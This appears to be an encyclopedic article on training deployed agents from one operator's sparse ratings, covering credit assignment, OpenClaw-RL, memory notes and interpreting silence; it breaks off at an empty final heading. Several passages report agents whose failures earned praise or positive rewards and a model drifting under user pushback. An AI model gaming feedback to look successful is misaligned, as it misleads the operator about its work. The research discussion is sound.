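# Sparse Feedback from a Single Operator as a Control Signal for Deployed Agents

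## How one person's ratings steer a working agent

Sparse feedback from a single operator is the thin stream of ratings and corrections that one person gives an AI agent while it works for them, and that a learning method uses to change what the agent does next. An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or editing files, and does not only answer questions. The operator is the person who uses the agent, rates it and ought to benefit from its work. (Some company documents use "operator" for a business that builds on a model, which is a different thing.)

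The agent takes an action, and the operator sees some part of the action or its result and occasionally rates it. A learning method turns the rating into a number, called the reward, and adjusts the agent's policy (how it chooses actions in each situation) to increase the reward. The agent then acts under the adjusted policy, so earlier ratings help shape the behaviour that the operator rates next.

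A rating is an explicit judgement of an action, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a score out of five. Operators can also write corrections, which state what the agent should have done. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how feedback to conversational agents breaks down, classes both as explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is a reaction that a program treats as a rating although the operator did not give it as one, such as undoing an edit or repeating a request. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains a personal agent while its owner uses it, counts a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction.

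Feedback is sparse when it covers only a small share of the agent's actions, and in practice that share can be below 1%. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers pressed thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, while the wording of their messages showed approval or annoyance in about 8%. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, reports 65 explicit dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions, compared with 10,337 cases in which users repeated themselves. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports the highest share of explicit ratings, at about 5% of interactions with a software agent.

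That last figure fits the example used in the sections below. An office manager has an agent that handles mail and bookings. It takes 40 actions a day, such as answering a caterer, moving a meeting, booking a train or filing an invoice, and the office manager rates about two of them. Over 30 days, that gives 60 ratings for 1,200 actions and leaves 1,140 unrated. The office manager approved of some of the unrated actions and never noticed others. If the agent archives a message by mistake, for example, the office manager sees nothing to object to. Even two ratings a day is a generous assumption for a real person. In the software-agent data, only 12.75% of users gave ratings in more than one session, and most of those stopped at two.

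### One rater in place of many

Developers have long used human judgements on a much larger scale before releasing a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The company hired and screened about 40 contractors, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked between four and nine alternative responses to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then trained the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. At 60 ratings a month, the office manager would need about 46 years to judge that many prompts once each.

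With so few ratings, the margin of error is wide. Suppose 42 of the month's 60 ratings are thumbs up, or 70%. Even if the 60 were a random sample of all the agent's work, the true share could plausibly be 12 points higher or lower. For a single kind of task with ten ratings, the margin is about 28 points, too wide to tell whether the operator prefers the agent's train bookings to its lunch orders.

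A lone rater also has nobody to check their judgements. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so one contractor's judgement was an unreliable predictor of another's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Disagreement between raters also helps identify hard cases and careless raters. The office manager's agent has only one rater, so it can use neither majority votes nor disagreement. Asking the same person three times in one afternoon is a poor substitute, because the same habits, knowledge and temper shape all three answers.

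The agent benefits from a rater who made the request and knows what they meant by it. OpenAI's contractors judged responses to requests that other people had written, and the InstructGPT paper acknowledges that they could misread what the writer meant. They also disagreed about the criteria. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, so an average of their ratings describes neither person's view. The office manager knows which supplier takes offence at short replies and which director hates early trains. To serve this one person, the agent needs to learn their odd tastes, which would be lost in ratings pooled from strangers.

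### A model of a single rating

Write rᵢ for the rating of action i. A simple model splits it into three parts:

rᵢ = j(aᵢ, tᵢ) + m(sᵢ) + eᵢ

Here j is the score the operator would give action aᵢ at time tᵢ on calm reflection, m is the effect of their mood in session sᵢ, which applies equally to every rating in that session, and eᵢ is error specific to one rating, such as from a hasty reading or a slip of the thumb. Because j depends on time, what the operator wants can change, and they can come to judge the same work more strictly. The indicator oᵢ is 1 if the operator rates the action and 0 if they do not, and the learning method receives rᵢ only when oᵢ = 1.

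Suppose an office manager would, on reflection, rate two train bookings 4 out of 5. They rate one after a tense phone call (mood −0.8, random error −0.2) and tap 3. They rate the other on a cheerful Friday (mood +0.5, random error +0.5) and tap 5. A learning method that ignores mood will attribute the difference to the bookings, and may attribute it to the train company or departure time. Averaging ten ratings from one bad morning reduces the random error but not the effect of the bad mood, so correcting for mood requires ratings from different sessions.

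Recommender systems have used this kind of breakdown for years. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2010), Koren fitted a version of it to more than 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 Netflix customers. The prediction starts from the overall average and adds an amount for the film and an amount for the customer. The customer's amount can change gradually over the years, and a separate term covers each day on which that customer gave ratings. Koren found that the ratings a customer gives in one day tend to cluster around a single value. Possible explanations include the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, and a different member of the household using the account. Of the time effects in this basic model, the sudden daily ones improved accuracy the most.

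Netflix could separate the effect of the day on a rating from the quality of the film because an average film had 5,600 ratings from other people. Nobody else rates the office manager's train bookings, so when Tuesday's two scores are low, the ratings alone cannot show whether the work was poor or the manager was having a bad day.

Choosing which actions to rate also distorts the feedback. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked 5,400 listeners of an internet radio service how often they rated songs. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. A method can safely ignore why ratings are missing only if they are "missing at random", meaning that, given the observed ratings, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on the unobserved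 ones. The listeners' answers suggest that it does. Suppose that 120 of the agent's 1,200 monthly actions are poor, and that the office manager rates 30 of the poor ones and 30 of the other 1,080. Half of the ratings would then be complaints, even though only 10% of the actions were poor.

Other parts of the model can also fail. The first is j, because there may be no considered judgement to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording and whatever was on their mind. In two sets of human judgements about AI, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements were pooled and often value-laden, so the figure does not carry over to an office. They also expect people to give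 stable answers when options clearly differ in quality, and a double-booked meeting room is such a case. Whether a condolence note struck the right tone may not be, and the office manager's answer could depend on what they had just read.

A stable judgement can still be based on incomplete information. Nam and colleagues note this limit of their own measure, since a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. If an operator never saw the invoice go into the wrong folder, neither reflection nor averaging will reveal the mistake.

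The arithmetic is a simplification too, because mood may stretch or compress the whole scale instead of shifting it. Koren got better predictions by allowing for that. A single score also gives little information about an action with several parts. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) sets out the learning problem for one target user, in which the learner receives one number between −1 and 1 for the complete action it took. The number does not show which part of the action earned it or how an alternative would have scored. The paper also assumes that the feedback scale stays the same from round to round, which simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful for a person over several months.

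### Whether a deployed agent should keep learning

Most deployed agents run on a model whose weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed after release. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the reasons: training infrastructure is expensive, new learning can overwrite old, and every update needs new safety checks.

In their position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that developers give up performance when they stop training an agent at release. They reason that no policy the agent can represent covers every situation in the world, so training never reaches a best policy that the developer could safely freeze. After release, the agent's own actions and outside conditions also change the world, people's goals shift, and situations arise that training never covered. If the agent still receives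 a reward signal, they argue, the best agent is one that keeps learning from it. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it on users' reactions every one and a half to two hours, and reported 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The authors add that the signal must exist and be trustworthy. They acknowledge that a home robot vacuum cleaner gets feedback that is "sporadic at best". An agent that receives 60 ratings a month is much closer to the vacuum cleaner than to Cursor Tab in how often it gets feedback.

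The main argument for leaving agents fixed is that a safety test describes the model that was tested, and a model that learns on the job moves away from that description. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument. In one of its scenarios, users push back when a model declines a request, many of them with honest reasons, and the model learns from their satisfaction to decline less over time. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise warns that a previously safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, through malicious users or by accident. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either degrades as the world changes or needs people to retrain it, and that both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy to switch to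 when the learning agent goes wrong.

The Oxford piece exempts agents that only consult a memory, reasoning that someone can delete a bad document. That exemption looks too generous. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) let agents store and reuse experience from harmless tasks, and attacks on them then succeeded more often for every model tested. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, count stored memory as a form of continual learning that is already widely used, along with learning within a conversation and changes to the weights. An agent with fixed weights can therefore still change as its memory grows. Memory can also improve performance. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a memory, used only one-bit verdicts to raise an agent's success rate on simulated banking tasks to 1.6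 times the baseline. In their test, however, every episode got a verdict and every verdict was correct.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran the whole loop with less reliable feedback. A small language model did 30 tasks a day for a simulated user and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, its performance improved and then declined. In the best version with user feedback, a separate frozen model read the user's reactions and passed on only clear verdicts. For two weeks, four of five such agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of the self-judging agents. In a customer-service test, where the simulated customer could not see whether the task was done, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

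The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the simulated users reacted far more often than 2 times in 40, so the timing of the decay is weak evidence about a larger agent in an office. The pattern is harder to dismiss, because across 97 two-week runs on an online-shopping test, the more failures an agent had among its lessons, the worse it performed by the end (a rank correlation of −0.81). For an operator like the office manager, the case for continued learning therefore depends on which of their reactions the agent treats as lessons.

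## How a rating changes the agent

A learning method must first identify which action a rating refers to, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose an office manager types "that was no good" after the agent has answered the caterer, moved a meeting, booked a train, filed an invoice and sent a reminder. The complaint could be about any of the five. Once the method has matched the rating to an action, it can change the agent in two main ways. It can adjust the model's weights, or it can leave them unchanged and write a note to a memory that the model reads later.

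### Which action a late rating refers to

One standard tool for credit assignment is the eligibility trace, which the lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe as "a short-term, fading memory". Every action leaves a mark, and all existing marks shrink by a fixed factor each time the agent acts again. When a rating arrives, the method applies it to each past action in proportion to what remains of its mark. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used a trace of this kind to train a small robot. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

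e ← λe + g (after every action)

θ ← θ + αfe (when feedback arrives)

θ stands for the weights, and g is the change in the weights that would make the latest action more likely. The trace e accumulates these changes, λ is the shrinking factor (between 0 and 1), f is the feedback, and α is a small number that sets the step size.

With λ = 0.5, the office agent's five actions have marks of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, counting back from the reminder. If the mistake was the train booking, it gets 13% of the blame and the harmless reminder gets 52%. Raising λ to 0.9 changes these shares to 20% and 24%, but four-fifths of the blame still falls on actions that were fine. Over many ratings the errors partly cancel, because a bad habit comes before complaints more often than a harmless action does, but with sixty ratings a month they cancel only a little.

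A trace also lets one rating apply to actions that nobody rated, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) recommends it for sparse feedback for that reason. But the method assumes that the trainer is watching. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected for a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and the trainer's reaction, whereas the office manager may take two hours to respond.

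An early system, TAMER, relied on the same short delays. Introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), it learns to predict how the trainer would rate each possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. When actions come too fast to rate individually, TAMER divides each rating among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be rating each one, given human reaction times. It does not update when the trainer gives no rating, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average, compared with five for the best rival learning program in the comparison. Some of the rivals reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the idea to learning from screen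 images, and its agents outplayed their trainers at a bowling video game after seven minutes of training. Knox and Stone left for later work the cases in which the trainer cannot see the behaviour or its results come late, both of which are common in an office.

An interface can remove part of the difficulty by putting a thumbs-down button next to each completed action. The rating then applies to the whole train booking, which involved reading the calendar, searching for trains, comparing fares and paying. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of one wrong tool call at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty. The operator can point to the faulty step with a sentence such as "you should have looked at my calendar first".

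### Reading feedback in the operator's next message

Operators write such sentences far more often than they press a button, so several methods take their feedback from the operator's next message. The operator doesn't have to do anything extra, but a program has to interpret the message.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested this with paid participants. They described abstract shapes, and a model had to pick the three to five shapes they meant out of ten, over as many as 20 turns. After each round of games, an untrained copy of the model labelled each choice using what the participant had said after it ("good", "not again", "try the other one"), since participants gave no ratings. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the labels. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The original model, brought back at the end,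 succeeded in 33% of games, so practice on the participants' side does not explain the gain.

The labels were fairly accurate. When the model labeled a reaction positive, human annotators judged it positive or neutral more than 90% of the time. The negative labels did not improve learning, and versions that ignored them did best. A complaint makes one choice less likely but doesn't show which of the many alternatives would have been right. An operator who speaks up mainly when something has gone wrong would give mostly this kind of feedback. Each round also gave a model about 2,400 turns to learn from. At 40 actions a day, the office agent would need two months to collect that many, even if the manager reacted to every one.

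A message contains more than approval or disapproval, and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use all of it without turning it into a label. They show the model the user's follow-up message and measure how likely the model would have been to write its earlier reply had it seen that message in advance. For each token (a word or part of a word) the training signal is

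A = log p(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) − log p(token, given the conversation alone)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The signal penalises the extra words but not the "YES". An unrelated follow-up message barely shifts the probabilities, so it has almost no effect on training. A bare thumbs down would be a poor input for this method because it contains no information about which words were at fault.

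### Changing the weights

OpenClaw-RL combines a label with the content of the message. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent that, as *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes it, runs on its owner's computer with full access to the system and connects to services such as email. Wang and colleagues keep the agent running while the training goes on in the background:

1. The agent replies or calls a tool. The user's next message, or the tool's output, goes to a second model, the judge, together with what the agent did.
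2. The judge votes +1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (unclear). The system can ask it several times, and the majority becomes the reward.
3. The judge also checks whether the message contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a hint of one to three sentences.
4. The system adds the hint to the original request and measures how likely the model would now be to write each part of its reply.
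5. After 16 samples, the system updates the weights, loads them into the running agent and starts collecting again.

The update reduces a number called the loss, which is the sum of two parts with equal weight:

L = L_reward + L_hint

The first part uses the judge's vote r. For each token of the reply it equals

L_reward = max(−rρ, −r · clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28))

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and clip keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. When r is +1, the loss falls as the token becomes more likely, until ρ reaches 1.28, and then stays flat. When r is −1, the loss falls until ρ reaches 0.8. A single update therefore has no incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20%. The method behind this part, GRPO, normally has the model answer the same request several times and compares the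 scores. A live user sees only one answer, so the vote itself has to serve.

The second part has the same form but replaces r with a separate value for each token, based on the difference the hint makes. Suppose the model opened its reply with a bold heading that had a probability of 0.6, and the hint "write without bold type" lowers this to 0.05. The difference in logarithms is about −2.5, which the system caps at −1 and then weights by the token's original probability. The heading becomes less likely, but the arithmetic below it hardly changes because it is just as probable with the hint as without it. A vote of −1 alone would have made both less likely.

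In a separate test on mathematics problems, training without the cap made replies increasingly long, until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when the cap was in place. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the system keeps the one that changes the model's most likely words the least. When Wang and colleagues picked a hint at random instead, the combined method lost its advantage over training on votes alone, taking 16.1 sessions to reach the target compared with 15.8 for votes alone.

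#### The test with three simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users played by a language model: a student doing mathematics homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher commenting on it. Each had a preference that their opening message did not mention. Training succeeded once the agent's reply to the opening message satisfied the user in three sessions in a row, which showed that the agent had learned the preference rather than just reacting to a complaint. The researchers ran every test five times.

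When the system trained one shared model on all three users' conversations, success took 10.3 sessions on average. Mem0, a memory system that stores notes without changing the model's weights, took 14.5 in the same arrangement. An agent with a single operator has no other users to learn from, so the relevant runs are the separate ones, with one model per user. The table gives their average number of sessions until success.

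| Simulated user | Preference | Votes and hints | Votes only | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | No bold type, numbered lists or boxed answers | 19.2 | 22.8 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | At least 100 tokens | 11.8 | 22.4 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | Warm phrases such as "well done!" | 14.0 | 18.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | | 15.0 | 21.1 | 15.1 |

For one user, then, changing the weights loses almost all of its advantage, at 15.0 sessions compared with 15.1. The student's agent learned almost six sessions sooner with the memory. Training the weights also needed eight graphics processors, four of them just for the updates. Wang and colleagues point out in its favour that, unlike changed weights, stored notes take up space in every later request.

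The preferences were also easy to detect and learn. A short program could check all three by looking for asterisks, counting tokens or searching for "excellent", and success did not depend on correct mathematics. In one example, a comment grew from "Correct answer: 189 hours" to several sentences of praise with five emoji. The office manager's wishes, such as a gentler tone with one supplier, are harder to detect and learn. The simulated users also gave frequent feedback, asking for a revision whenever a reply missed their preference.

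The judge's instructions can also lead to wrong ratings. The judge rates every request for a change as negative and treats the user moving on as positive. If the office manager's plans change and they write "make it Thursday instead", the agent receives −1 for a booking that was right when it made it. A tool output without an error also counts as success, so a payment for the wrong train receives +1 as soon as the confirmation arrives. The judge sees only the agent's latest output and what came next, so OpenClaw-RL in effect assigns credit by assuming that people comment on whatever has just happened. The eleven o'clock complaint about the train would therefore count against the reminder.

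#### Speed, reach and reversal

How quickly a rating takes effect depends on what counts as a sample. OpenClaw-RL can use nearly every exchange, so an agent that takes 40 actions a day could collect the 16 samples needed to start a training step in less than a day. If the system accepted only the office manager's two explicit ratings a day, collecting 16 would take eight days. The mistake could recur several times during those eight days, and one update may not be enough to stop it.

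An update can change much more than the action the operator rated, because the same weights produce everything the model writes. This is useful when a complaint about one long email makes all emails shorter, but it can also make the model worse at tasks nobody is checking. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, and most of them improved or held steady on every benchmark. The smallest rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on a test of general helpfulness but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. Chen and colleagues likewise thought their models had probably lost some general ability while getting better at the shapes game.

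Undoing a single rating is difficult. Each update blends 16 samples into one change across a very large number of weights, and nobody can isolate the part that came from one mistaken thumbs down. The developer can restore a copy of the weights saved before that update, but the agent loses everything it has learned since. To keep that learning, the developer would have to store the samples used after that copy was saved and retrain on all but the bad one.

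### Writing to a memory

The second route leaves the weights unchanged. After a rating or correction, a model writes a short note in plain language, and the agent reads the note when it next faces a similar task. In OpenClaw, the notes are files on the owner's computer. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset*, the agent loads these files at the start of every session and updates them on its own, and the owner can edit them directly.

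Tablan and colleagues measured how much such notes help and whether a full correction helps more than a verdict. Their agent handled customer service for a bank and had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, with a simulated customer whose wording varied. In one condition, the agent learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In a third, it could search the same documents but kept no notes.

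At the end of an attempt, the agent wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". If it knew only that it had failed, it could record only what to avoid. The system accepted no notes during an attempt, so that a mistake the agent was confident about could not enter the memory before the verdict. On later attempts, the agent saw these rules only if it searched the memory.

With Mistral Large as the underlying model, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. The gap between verdicts and corrections was wider on the 84 tasks that the agent never solved without notes. Corrections led to at least one success on 22 of these tasks and verdicts on only five, since an agent that knows only that it failed still has to find the right answer. Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from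 24.8% to 39.7%. Although the agent that received verdicts succeeded less often, it repeated its successes more reliably. After a success, it solved the same task again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections.

The corrections in this test were as reliable as the verdicts, and each one listed every action the agent should have taken. The office manager would write only "wrong train". Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in real use can be late, missing or wrong, but they did not test how much of this their memory can tolerate. If the manager mis-tapped one rating in ten and the agent wrote a rule for each, the memory would gain six false rules a month, and the agent would keep applying them as readily as the true ones.

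Detailed feedback can also beat a right-or-wrong verdict when it is used to train a model's weights. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on step-by-step criticism of its attempts, and it scored 16 points higher than with a right-or-wrong reward. OpenClaw-RL seems to contradict this, since training on hints alone took 29.4 sessions per user and training on votes alone took 21.1. The likely reason is that OpenClaw-RL gets a hint only when the user happens to write a correction, whereas Kara and Ersoy used a second model to criticise the attempts. Corrections are the most informative feedback an agent receives from a single busy operator, but there may be too few of them to train on.

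A memory suits this situation because one correction is enough to write a rule, and the rule can take effect at once. How widely the rule helps depends on whether the agent retrieves it at the right moment. A rule that begins "when booking a train for the director" doesn't help with flights unless the agent recognises that the tasks are similar. A broader rule covers more cases but can also be applied where it doesn't fit. Tablan and colleagues think some of their rules were misapplied in situations that only looked similar, although their agents lost only a few tasks, no more than would be expected by chance.

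A saved note can also fail to influence the agent at all. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a test of whether agents gain skill over a long series of tasks, ran OpenClaw with its scheduled memory tidying switched on. This process is supposed to move important notes into the file that the agent reads in every session, but only if the agent's own searches have already found a note repeatedly, using at least three different queries. No note qualified. The researchers had not configured the memory search at first, but when they did so for a shorter run, still no note moved. An operator who sees the agent save a correction therefore cannot be sure that the agent will read it next week.

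Notes are easier to undo than changes to weights. The office manager can open the file, find "always book the 7:02" and delete it without changing anything else the agent has learned, though this doesn't cancel tickets the agent has already bought under that rule. Deletion is less effective in systems that process their notes. The memory that Tablan and colleagues used merges similar rules and derives new ones from groups of related rules, so a bad rating can still influence the agent after the note it first produced is deleted.

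### Using both routes in one agent

The two routes work at different speeds, and an agent can use both. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn failures into written skills, such as "always verify a file path before reading", which the agent can use within seconds. Weight training follows days later or longer, once enough samples have accumulated. It runs only while the user is away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or when the user's calendar shows a meeting. In a simulation of 44 working days, written skills alone raised accuracy by up to 32% in relative terms. With weight training added, Kimi-K2.5's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 40.6%. As in the banking test, feedback was plentiful, because each new question came with an automatic check of the previous answer.

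Combining the routes creates a timing problem. Suppose the agent books an early train, the office manager objects and the agent writes a skill that prevents a repeat. If weight training later uses the same complaint, it penalises the model for a fault that the skill has already corrected. Xia and colleagues avoid this by labelling each sample with the version of the skill collection in use at the time. Whenever the collection changes, they discard all samples from earlier versions.

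MetaClaw can follow that rule and still gather enough samples because a model scores every task. The rule would be a problem for an agent that trained only on explicit ratings. At two ratings a day, the office agent needs eight days to gather 16 samples. If it wrote even one new skill a week, it would discard its samples each time before it had enough to train on, and would learn only through its memory.

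## What the operator leaves unrated

In a month of 1,200 actions, the office manager leaves 1,140 unrated. Silence after a train booking can mean that the manager liked it, disliked it but was too busy to object, never looked at it, or was bored with rating bookings. The log looks the same in all four cases. Every learning method must handle silence somehow, and each way of doing so relies on an assumption about what it means. TAMER skips unrated actions, which is harmless only if silence is equally common after good and bad work. OpenClaw-RL's judge counts silence in the agent's favour when the user moves on to something else. Other methods record a reward of zero, halfway between praise and complaint.

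### Silence as evidence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, start from dog training. If a trainer gives treats for good behaviour and never scolds, a missing treat suggests to the dog that it did something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds suggests that its behaviour was fine.

Their model describes a trainer with three probabilities. The trainer judges whether an action was right and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If it seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of silence is therefore

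P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the office manager misjudges one action in ten (ε = 0.1), praises nearly everything that looks right (μ₊ = 0.1) and seldom complains (μ₋ = 0.9). Silence then follows a right action with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the probability that it was right from 0.5 to 0.18. If the manager instead complains readily and seldom praises (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), silence raises that probability to 0.82.

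| Manager's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Probability right after thumbs up | After thumbs down | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Mostly complains | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

What silence tells us depends entirely on the manager's rating habits, while a thumbs up or down carries the same information regardless of them. If a manager's feedback is mostly praise, silence is nearly as bad a sign as a thumbs down.

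Loftin and colleagues built this model into a learning algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), which *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* had introduced. For each situation, SABL stores the probability that each possible action is the right one, starting with equal probabilities. After every action it updates all of them:

new P(a is right) ∝ P(the feedback received, if a is right) × old P(a is right)

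It then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the agent can answer the caterer formally or casually, and it answers casually. If the manager's feedback is mostly praise, silence lowers "casual" to 0.18 and raises "formal" to 0.82, even though the agent has never tried a formal reply.

How often the agent is right to begin with matters as much as the manager's rating habit. If nine in ten of its actions are right, an action left unrated by a manager who mostly praises is still probably right, though the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.66.

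This may help explain a result from Cederborg, Grover and colleagues' *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, in which 26 volunteers judged recorded Pac-Man moves as correct or bad and stayed silent on about 30% of them. A learning program played better when it read silence as "good" than when it read it as "bad", even for volunteers told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. But the recorded moves were better than random ones, and the program also played better when every move was marked "good" than when every move was marked "bad". Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the advantage, so the result does not establish that people in general mean approval by silence.

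The model also assumes that the trainer sees every action, but an office manager does not. Suppose the manager mostly complains but sees only one action in ten. Silence then follows 98.2% of right actions and 91.8% of wrong ones, so one silence raises the probability that the action was right only from 0.50 to 0.52. Forty silences about the same habit would raise it to 0.94, provided that the manager had a separate one-in-ten chance of noticing each action. But if the manager never opens the archive folder, forty silences about archived messages provide no evidence. An interface that records which items the manager has opened lets the agent distinguish these two cases.

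### Learning what a person's silence means

SABL must be given the trainer's habit in advance. To see how habits vary, Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog on a web page. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run to the correct side. Trainers could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right moves and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

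| Strategy | Responds to most right moves | Responds to most wrong moves | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 |
| Inactive | No | No | 3 |

These counts come from volunteers, many of whom the researchers recruited through dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Among paid crowd workers, 83% to 88% of sessions were balanced, depending on whether the trainee looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Hardly anyone in either group relied mainly on punishment.

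An office manager may well behave differently from the participants in these studies, who had nothing to do except teach. The manager has other work and may stop to rate only when something has gone wrong. It is safest to conclude that an agent cannot infer one person's rating habits from a group average.

The extended algorithm, I-SABL (inferring SABL), estimates the habit during training. Some situations collect enough explicit ratings to show which action is right. The algorithm can then check how often right and wrong actions in those situations met with silence, and apply the answer elsewhere. If the manager has clearly approved of the 9:15 train and later bookings of the 9:15 pass without comment, silence probably means approval. I-SABL starts by treating all values of μ₊ and μ₋ as equally likely. It then alternates between weighing those values against the record and choosing, for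 each situation, the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = α × (praises for a − punishments for a) + β × (silences after a)

The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β is positive if silence has tended to follow correct actions, negative if it has tended to follow incorrect ones, and close to zero if it shows no pattern.

In the first volunteer study, dogs trained with SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions. Dogs trained with two rival methods, which treated feedback as a number to maximise, did so in 17% and 19%. SABL's advantage must have come from treating ratings as fallible evidence about which move was right, not from interpreting silence, because it assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored unrated moves, as did one of the rivals. The second study tested silence more directly by comparing SABL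 with I-SABL, which could learn from unrated moves. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Only 26 people completed any training in that study, and most sessions were reward-focused, where interpreting silence helps most.

In tests with simulated trainers, the algorithms had to find which of 192 possible routes through a grid the trainer wanted. With a trainer who mostly praised, SABL needed 65 steps on average if it was set to expect mostly praise and 153 if it ignored silence. If it was set to expect mostly complaints, it failed in most runs because it treated each silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL, which was not given the trainer's habit in advance, needed 69 steps. With a trainer who mostly complained, I-SABL found the route after only 15 explicit ratings. This is encouraging for a busy operator, though the simulated trainer followed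 the feedback model exactly and watched every step.

I-SABL also depends on situations that recur with the same right answer each time. The dog met the same 12 positions repeatedly, so one clear rating could be used to judge many later moves. An office agent rarely receives the same email twice, so it would have to group similar tasks, but a rating for one message to a supplier may not apply to the next.

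People change how they give feedback, too. In the first volunteer study, 15% of sessions began with one strategy and ended with another. One participant praised every correct move at first, then only some of them once the dog had improved. Silence meant that the dog had made a mistake early in the session, but by the end it often followed correct moves.

### Cobot and the users who stopped rating

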